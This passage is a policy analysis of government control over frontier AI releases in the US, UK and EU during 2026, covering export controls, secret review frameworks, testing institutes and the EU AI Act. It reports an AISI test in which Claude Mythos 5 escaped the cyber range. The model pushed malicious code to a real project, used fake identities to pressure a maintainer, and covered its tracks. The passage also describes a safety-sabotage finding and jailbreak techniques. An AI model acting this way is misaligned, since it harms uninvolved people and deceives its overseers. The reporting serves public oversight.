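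Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was plausible on its face, but the Harvard essay called it novel and uncertain. No published ruling has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic had more to lose from a long dispute, and it negotiated.

### The terms on which the models came back

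The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter, and to their foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, the day after he lifted the controls on both models.

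By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The settlement therefore inconvenienced ordinary programmers, and it improved security only slightly if Anthropic's tests were right.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier work, but the company announced these commitments on the day it got its models back, so it is hard to tell how voluntary the commitments were.

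*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, examines Lutnick's letter of 30 June. In it, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Customers who had lost the model for 18 days had no say in either decision.

Part of the difficulty in June was that nobody had agreed on how bad a jailbreak must be before a government acts. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each jailbreak on four points:

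- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily others could discover it.

On Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score very low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same. With an agreed scale, both sides would have known what evidence to look for, though the government would still have had to decide which account to believe.

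### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company said that the government had asked for the limited release, and that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities and identified the partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch.

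OpenAI described the limited preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The delay had lasted about two weeks.

This was a milder intervention than the June letter. OpenAI received a request, kept its model running for some customers and lost little time. It also suggests that the administration had aims beyond punishing Anthropic, with which it was already in a legal fight over the military use of AI. But Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the action against Anthropic. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treated the two companies differently because of risk or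 because of political relations.

### The secret framework

The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, companies can submit closed models for review under agreed security terms. The framework does not restrict open models once a developer has released them.

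The exemption for open models limits what the framework can achieve. A Chinese laboratory that publishes a powerful model's weights has no reason to seek the US government's approval, and the framework gives officials no power over it. Only American companies with closed models are likely to face a delay. The administration has considered separate measures against Chinese models.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*). Officials had shown it to selected technology companies but generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The organisations argued that this helps the biggest companies. A large developer can design its next model and plan its launch around rules that a smaller competitor cannot read.

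Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that the organisation wanted the documents because the executive was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

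The refusal came on 30 October. The government had to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list. It contains 30 records with 60 pages in total:

| Record | Dates | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, seven pages | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged internal advice |
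| A draft executive order on AI security, seven pages | 24 May | Privileged internal advice |
| 27 emails and one letter to AI companies naming approved trusted partners, 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The government said that the names of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists it had received. This suggests that companies propose their customers and officials clear them, which would fit the joint choice described in the order. If so, an organisation that is not already a customer of a leading developer may struggle to get access. De Mooy put the number of organisations with access at roughly 100 in early August and found no published criteria for joining them.

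The emails began five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were clearing early users while still writing the rules. When Protect Democracy asked for records of the legal authority for the system, the government pointed to the draft order from May, which it also withheld.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published benchmark would help developers train a model to score just under the threshold, and might reveal what the NSA knows about attacks. A list of trusted partners could show foreign spies whom to target. These reasons do not obviously apply to the length of a review or the rules for becoming a partner. Export controls offer a precedent, as De Mooy points out. For decades the government published thresholds, such as encryption key length, so that companies knew whether the rules applied to them, but kept its assessment methods classified.

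Bot Mutiny's report of 6 November found no court ruling on the government's reasons for secrecy. The framework was still secret at that point.

### The argument that this is licensing without a statute

The June letter, the GPT-5.6 preview and the secret framework led several critics to the same charge. Conner makes it most fully in an article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The argument can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

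1. Leading developers now wait for the government's approval before they release their strongest models widely.
2. They wait because the government can punish a company that goes ahead without approval.
3. Congress has not given the government the power to require such approval.
4. The government is therefore running a licensing system without a law behind it.

The best evidence that developers wait for approval is GPT-5.6, because OpenAI said openly that it had changed the launch at the government's request. The administration replies that the company agreed, as the order allows, and that section 3(c) rules out any duty to ask. One delayed launch would not prove much about a whole industry, but the emails naming trusted partners continued into mid-September, so the practice of clearing early users lasted well beyond that case. There is no public information on how often, if ever, a developer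 has gone ahead without approval.

The administration can say that the June letter was not a punishment for staying out of a voluntary scheme. Anthropic had worked with the government before the model's release, and officials acted because they thought the model was dangerous and the company was unwilling to fix it. This is a fair point about the motive, but it does little to reassure other developers, because it means that even a company that cooperates can lose its model within hours.

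When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path set out in the order. A company that hears this from the head of the export-control bureau has good reason to think a government request is not entirely voluntary. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have delayed GPT-5.6 without the example of Anthropic, but the threat does not depend on that case.

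Just Security notes that the order invokes no statute, and argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory licence without one. The administration can answer that a voluntary scheme needs no statute and that the June letter had one, the Export Control Reform Act. Each answer is reasonable for the part of the system it covers, but the government is using the threat of its powers under the Act to secure cooperation with a review that Congress never made compulsory. Even if the Act covers remote access to a model, it does not clearly authorise a general review of new models before release.

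The conclusion is mostly right for closed models from the leading American developers, though "licensing" is an imperfect word for it. No company has to apply for a permit, the framework doesn't cover open models, and a developer willing to fight in court can release its model. The June letter is legally weak, so such a developer would have a real chance of winning. But it might lose its model for weeks in the meantime, as Anthropic did, and few companies in this market would take that risk.

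A proper licensing law would also give developers protections they now lack. De Mooy wants the government to publish which kinds of capability lead to a review and to set a maximum length for the review. After that time, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. A developer that was ruled against would get written reasons and could appeal to a different authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed and with what results. Several bills in Congress would put parts of the system into law.

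Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security, though he did expect further rules on frontier releases. He is partly right, because the government got a model offline in hours, and a hearing beforehand would have been useless if the model had really been helping people attack power grids. This supports emergency powers with a review soon afterwards, but it does not justify keeping the ordinary rules for choosing early users secret or denying a company an appeal once the emergency has passed.

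Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to rule out. Conner imagines an administration that gives one political party's national committee early access before an election and refuses the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but with the names and criteria both secret, the public would have no reliable way to find out if it did.

### The six tasks under this arrangement

The agencies share most of the tasks with developers, and the order's wording differs in places from what happened in 2026.

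| Task | Under the order | In practice, June to early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting access standards | Agencies design a voluntary framework with developers | The framework exists but is secret |
| Granting access | The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days | Developers agree, knowing that export controls are possible |
| Testing | Agencies run the classified benchmark and the NSA director designates covered models | CAISI also assesses models and safeguards |
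| Deciding on release and early users | The developer decides on release; both sides choose trusted partners | OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 until the government agreed to a broad launch |
| Checking those decisions | No independent body has this task | Congress asks questions and a nonprofit sues for documents |
| Withdrawing access | Not covered | The Commerce Department forced two models offline under export law |

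The NSA's special knowledge is a reason to give it a large part in testing, but a much weaker reason to leave the checks to the same administration that chose the early users. The order does not address those checks.

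## The view that state institutes should test models without licensing them

On this view, a state institute should test a model, tell the developer and the government how dangerous it is, and leave the decision to release it to somebody else. Britain's AISI has worked this way since 2023, and the US government set up CAISI to work in a similar way. In 2026, a model attacked a real software project during one of AISI's tests, and the White House took closer control of CAISI.

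### The case for a tester without a veto

Testing a frontier model takes people who understand how such models work, and many of them work for the developers. UK AISI has hired over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It pays less than private companies, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, but its offer to recruits includes early access to the best models.

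A government body can also work with official secrets, which most private evaluators can't. CAISI planned to test models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). And an institute has no model to sell, so it loses no customers when a model does badly on a test.

The main argument against giving AISI a veto is that developers would cooperate less. They now give AISI access to versions of their models with the safety filters off, sometimes before the models are finished. If AISI could block a release, any awkward result might become evidence against the company, and its lawyers would want to control what the testers saw. Engineers are more likely to answer testers frankly if the testers can only advise.

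Scientists may also report test results more honestly if they don't have to decide whether to license the model. Results are often uncertain, and an institute that only runs tests can say so. A licensing body has to approve or reject the model based on the same results, then defend its decision against a company that stands to lose a lot of money.

This is plausible but hard to test, because neither institute has ever had a veto. Developers may also cooperate partly because they expect a law to compel them if they refuse, in which case the success of the voluntary system depends partly on that possibility.

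### How the institutes get models and what they do with them

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It gets unreleased models through voluntary arrangements with their developers, and it has a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind. The government gave the taskforce that became AISI an initial £100 million in 2023.

The institute tests what models can do, for example in cyberattacks, and how well their safeguards hold. It also studies how models persuade people and whether they would sabotage research on AI safety. It shares its findings with developers, policymakers and allied governments, and publishes some of them, including results that a developer would probably not choose to publicise. For example, the AI Security Institute reported that neither Anthropic's Mythos Preview nor its Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research,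 but that Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way at about twice the rate of the older Opus 4.6. The testers could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised a test.

The Commerce Department re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let it look for cyberattack risks, military misuse and other threats to national security. They built on earlier agreements, which the parties had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Commerce Department then removed the details of the May 2026 agreements from its website, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

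Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, but not all of them prioritise testing unreleased models. Japan's institute, founded in 2024 inside a government agency for information technology, devoted much of its early work to guides that help companies test their own systems. An institute like this needs much less from developers, but it also learns less about upcoming models. AISI does some of this work too, by providing free testing software called Inspect that other national institutes and independent evaluators use.

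### Findings that changed a product

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that government testers had found in their systems. OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said that government testers had found a way to disguise harmful exchanges so that its filters missed them. The company redesigned that part of its safeguards because patching the single trick would have left the underlying weakness in place.

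These are good results for bodies that have no power to compel developers. But the developers already had strong reasons to agree, since they would not want to sell a product that strangers can take over. These cases are weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a finding that would delay a launch.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a broader figure from the British department's annual report, that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. This shows that the testers find flaws, but not how many of them the developers repaired or how serious they were.

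### The July 2026 test

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks used for practice attacks. Each model had to find a protected piece of data inside the network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models, with the developers' cyber filters switched off and open access to the internet. AISI allowed this access because a human attacker would have it too.

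In ten of the runs, a model took action against real people or organisations. Nine were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

The worst case began after Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means, according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026). The model detected that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and searched for the project that appeared to supply the machine's software. The people who ran that project had nothing to do with the test.

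The model submitted malicious code to the project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

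AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July, when general monitoring showed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test while it ran.

AISI and Anthropic both examined the obvious defence of the model, that it thought the whole thing was an exercise, and published their accounts on 23 October. For AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulated copies. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar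 results, though the problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), faulty instructions told the model not to use the intended solution, which made the task very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. This explains only part of the behaviour, because AISI saw similar conduct in some runs where the model had the instructions it needed. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning that the model did not reliably act as its developers intended. It reported that newer models began the same attack far less often when it replayed the scenario.

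Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such conduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right because a model that readily dismisses its victims as imaginary in a test could do the same in ordinary use, and a person monitoring its reasoning might accept the excuse.

For a state institute, the incident cuts both ways. AISI found the behaviour, stopped it and published an account within a week, including its own mistakes. It is hard to think of many government bodies that would have been as open. But the test exposed outsiders to a risk they had not agreed to, and nobody outside AISI had to approve the design. AISI has since changed its rules:

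- staff must justify internet access for each test;
- new monitoring is to flag or block forbidden actions during a run;
- extra checks should confirm that the model can solve the task by the intended route.

### Who answers for harm during an authorised test

Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that AISI is responsible. The companies made the models, but AISI ran the operation. It chose the task and the level of internet access, and asked for the filters to be off.

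Anthropic's share of the responsibility is harder to settle. Its model deceived people without being instructed to, and AISI says it had not previously been clear that a model trained to behave well needed to be told not to. But both Anthropic and AISI knew that AISI would run the model without cyber safeguards. Anthropic had reported three incidents of its own five days before AISI published. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models in those cases reached the internet because of an error in an outside contractor's test environment. Both public and private testers had therefore relied on models to stay within limits that nobody was properly enforcing.

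Under English law, a person or organisation has to answer for harm caused by an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded that existing contract and negligence rules can deal with many such harms. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks breach of a website's terms may be the most immediate claim, and GitHub has confirmed that the agents broke its terms.

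Criminal law fits less well. Britain's main computer misuse statute dates from 1990. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, writing about a separate intrusion by an OpenAI system, sees a possible gap where someone carelessly releases a system that then breaks into a computer without anyone directing it to.

The July test caused no known damage, so no court has had to decide who is liable. The maintainer of a small software project harmed by such a test should not have to prove whether the test design or the model's training was more at fault. A government that wants its scientists to run dangerous tests can afford to insure the public against them, so it would be fairer for the institute to compensate outsiders first and then split the cost with the developer under a prior agreement.

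AISI also said it intended to have METR review the incident independently, and that the two were still agreeing on the scope. This is better than no review, but AISI chose its own reviewer and was negotiating the terms, much as developers do when they invite AISI to test their models.

### CAISI's restrictions and its present status

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal relied on unnamed sources and reported that the pause would last while the administration put the President's executive order into effect.

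The closest thing to a formal record of the restriction is two letters from members of Congress, both of which rely on press reports. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible. He argued that published tests help other researchers and that American businesses have learned from them about security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the reported block on CAISI's assessments.

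The halt was only partial, since in July, after the reported instruction, NIST's website carried a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, by CAISI and AISI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Officials may have allowed reports on Chinese models while holding back those on American ones, but the administration has not published a rule that would confirm or refute this.

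CAISI also lost two leaders within months. According to Khanna, the administration removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked for Anthropic, four days after he took charge in April. His successor, Chris Fall, lasted three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Fall's July departure as a resignation, but Khanna cites reports that the White House forced him out. The director of NIST, Arvind Raman, then took over temporarily.

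Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, so White House involvement began before the executive order. Reuters also used a new name for CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

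By 8 November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration had finished its secret framework three months earlier, so implementing the order no longer explains much of the lack of published research.

Some White House direction is defensible because several agencies now examine the same models and need coordination, and because publishing a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help attackers. Neither reason requires the government to withhold every general finding. AISI has published many of its own without giving attackers instructions.

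The American case shows that an institute with nothing to sell, though independent of the companies, can still depend heavily on the politicians above it. AISI is also part of a ministry, so its openness in August depended on the choices of its leaders and ministers. Parliament or Congress could reduce this dependence by requiring an institute to publish summaries and giving its director a fixed term, without giving it power over releases.

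### Legal power, goodwill and the move to security

AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and its scientific skill is no use without one to test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it can no longer count on early access, because it lost that access for 17 days in the autumn after the White House intervened.

Supporters of the voluntary system can answer that it has produced years of tests without a law, and that legislation might be out of date by the time it passed. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in August the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out giving it a basis in law. A law could require companies to hand over models for testing without giving the state the power to forbid their release. The cooperation argument is a much stronger objection to a veto than to a testing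 requirement, although a company that is forced to hand over a model may still volunteer less to the testers.

An institute can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, since anyone can download the weights. AISI has done so to measure how far open models trail closed ones in cyber skills. It found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Such tests give a government a rough idea of when a dangerous skill will become widely available, but they cannot replace examining the closed model before its release.

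Critics also complain that the institutes have drifted from safety to security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute dropped "Safety" from its name a few months later. Critics worry that a body concerned with spies, hackers and weapons will neglect harms that matter to the public but not to the defence establishment.

AISI can answer this complaint fairly well. It still studies persuasion and whether models obey their instructions, and its investigation of the July incident examined the model's conduct as much as its hacking skill. The complaint applies more to CAISI, whose May agreements concentrated on national security. Even within national security, its work seems to have narrowed. Khanna writes that CAISI reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's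 action plan had asked for that research.

### The tasks an institute would take on

An institute's main task is testing. It can influence access standards by explaining what a good test needs and by sharing testing software such as Inspect, but it has to negotiate the terms of access with each developer. The developer grants access, decides on release and chooses the early users. It can also withdraw the model from customers or from the institute.

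The institute can help check release decisions by comparing its findings with what the developer says in its system card. It can do this in private, but outsiders benefit only if it is allowed to publish the results. If it finds a serious danger that the developer ignores, it can warn ministers, who need some other legal power to act.

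## The view that a regulator should have a legal right of access

A state institute that relies on goodwill can test only the models that developers agree to share. On this view, the law should require developers to give a public regulator access to their models, and the regulator should be able to fine those that refuse. The European Union has such a law, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. California and New York require much less of developers. Several proposals from 2026 would give the US government new powers over model releases.

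### The case for a duty in law

A legal duty makes access more certain. When Britain's AISI lost early access to American models in the autumn of 2026, it had no right to demand it back. A company bound by statute must provide access even at a bad time, such as when a test might delay a launch. Outside testing matters most in such cases, which is also when voluntary agreements are least dependable.

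A legal duty to provide access also treats competitors more equally, because no company can gain an advantage by refusing. When testing is voluntary, a company that agrees to it spends staff time and risks an embarrassing result or a late release, while a rival that declines avoids all this.

A legal right of access also gives companies a decision they can appeal, because the regulator has to name the legal provision it is using and a court can decide whether that provision applies. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 in response to a government request, so it had no formal decision to challenge. Anthropic received a binding decision that month, the export-control letter, but without a hearing or published criteria.

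Engineers may be less open with an inspector who can fine their employer. Supporters can reply that a regulator does not have to start with its strongest powers, and the EU's approach shows how this might work.

### The powers in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are building such a model, and must assess and reduce its risks.

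The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Its main powers are in Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the Act, which the table summarises from the Commission's July 2026 edition.

| Provision | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and other information | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so; demand access, including to source code | Either the documents were insufficient or the aim is to investigate systemic risk; the AI Office must first consult a board of member states |
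| Article 93 | Request safety measures, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
| Article 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach must be intentional or negligent; the developer can respond before the decision |

The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access even if the model later proves safe. Otherwise, a developer with something to hide might do better to refuse and leave the regulator without evidence. For a company with annual sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

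But the Act does not require an official evaluation of every model, or any approval before release. The European Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers when talks are not enough. Most models may therefore never undergo an official evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission would evaluate a model. When the Commission requests access, its decision must specify which parts of the model it wants, by what technical means and by when. It can ask for far more access than most voluntary agreements provide, including the weights, the source code, the servers on which the model runs, and the ability to inspect and change the system during use. It can also demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

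The Commission can require a developer to turn off logging of the testers' activity. This stops the developer from learning the test questions, but it also removes a record that could help trace a leak.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their independence, including any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert in writing. The independence requirement could be awkward to apply, because the most experienced testers of frontier models have often worked with the companies that make them. However, the regulation does not automatically exclude experts who have had such contracts.

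The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and the developer appears to have broken the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. A developer might challenge this power in court, because the four articles of the Act do not mention it and Article 93 refers only to requesting measures.

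The ordinary procedure gives developers more protection. They get at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and their answer can be up to 50 pages plus annexes. They can also see the documents behind those findings, with business secrets removed. If the Commission fines them, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Act's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. The July 2026 amendments kept that date but postponed the rules for AI systems in high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The detailed regulation on evaluations came into force on 10 August, according to the Future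 of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

### The first use of the powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

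The most advanced developers had to answer more questions than the rest. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euractiv, says that the Commission asked selected developers how they protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems. It also asked what access they give external evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations. A regulator can therefore request documents to find out how well outside testing works, without testing a model itself.

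Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests did not go to every developer because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. This is sensible, but it weakens the claim that a legal duty treats companies equally. Although the same law applies to all of them, the Commission still decides which ones to question and how rigorously.

The first hard case involved OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed in July that their models had broken into outside organisations during testing. An OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. This is a modest example of what legal powers add, since an institute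 without them would have had to accept the documents or keep asking.

The requests may also have exposed a gap in the law, because the Act exempts research and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the testing during which the models escaped. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the dispute as a first test of the Act. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the regulator's rights are weakest before release, when state institutes do much of their most useful work.

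By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to the Bloomberg article cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies, and it had not announced an evaluation under Article 92. The EU's experience so far shows that a regulator can get answers from the leading developers, but not yet whether it can get full access to a model or make good use of it.

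### External evaluation under the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk but does not require them to involve outsiders. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. The code is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way.

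Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories should have qualified independent evaluators test a model as well as testing it themselves. Evaluators should get "appropriate" access, which could range from a chat window to the weights, and enough information, computing power and time. The code's example of enough time for most evaluations is at least 20 business days. The week allowed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about a quarter of that, even though Anthropic had signed the code some weeks before releasing the model.

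There are two exemptions from external evaluation:

- the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model whose risks the developer has good reason to consider acceptable;
- the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any.

A developer that uses the exemption for failing to find an evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The exemption is understandable, because few organisations have the necessary skills and security. But the developer judges who is qualified, and strict criteria could leave it with nobody to appoint. The exemption for similar models also depends on the developer's own assessment, which is what an external evaluation is supposed to check.

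Under the code, signatories should also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after its release. This access helps evaluators find problems that appear only later, but it cannot replace testing before release, which might change whether or how the model is released.

The list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act. The Commission can take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which gives companies some reason to sign. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in its first months of enforcement will influence whether developers take the code seriously.

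### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and the company's measures to reduce them. When it releases a new model, the company must also report how far outside evaluators were involved.

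The law makes companies disclose their use of outside assessors, but it does not require them to use any, and it gives the state no right to test a model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with legislators that brought it close to the California law. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious safety incidents and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Like the California law, though, it relies mainly on disclosure when it comes to outside assessment.

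Disclosure rules have some value. If a company has to disclose that nobody outside it examined its model, customers and journalists can ask why. But the rules are of little help if the company is willing to accept the criticism.

### The federal bills of 2026

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would go further than the state laws. According to De Mooy, it would combine disclosure requirements with independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. An audit requirement comes close to a right of access if the auditor can insist on seeing the model itself, not just the company's documents about it.

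The bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the California law, ten times the EU's figure. De Mooy explains that such thresholds are attractive because a company can measure its computing and knows the number before training starts. But better algorithms can produce a stronger model with less computing, and later adjustments can make a model much more capable without pushing it over the threshold. De Mooy would use computing only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous abilities. She also points out that current laws apply to models individually, while some risks arise when several models share tools and data.

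Other bills would deal with emergencies. The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of the problems of federal control over models. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. These limits would apply whatever legal authority the government used. Otherwise, an administration could avoid a new law's protections by returning to export controls.

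### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in June 2026 that the government should be able to block a model after a third-party assessment, with legal protections against arbitrary use of that power. His plan is stricter than the AI Act in one respect, because an outside assessment would come before the release decision. It would also separate the people who examine the model from those who decide whether to block it.

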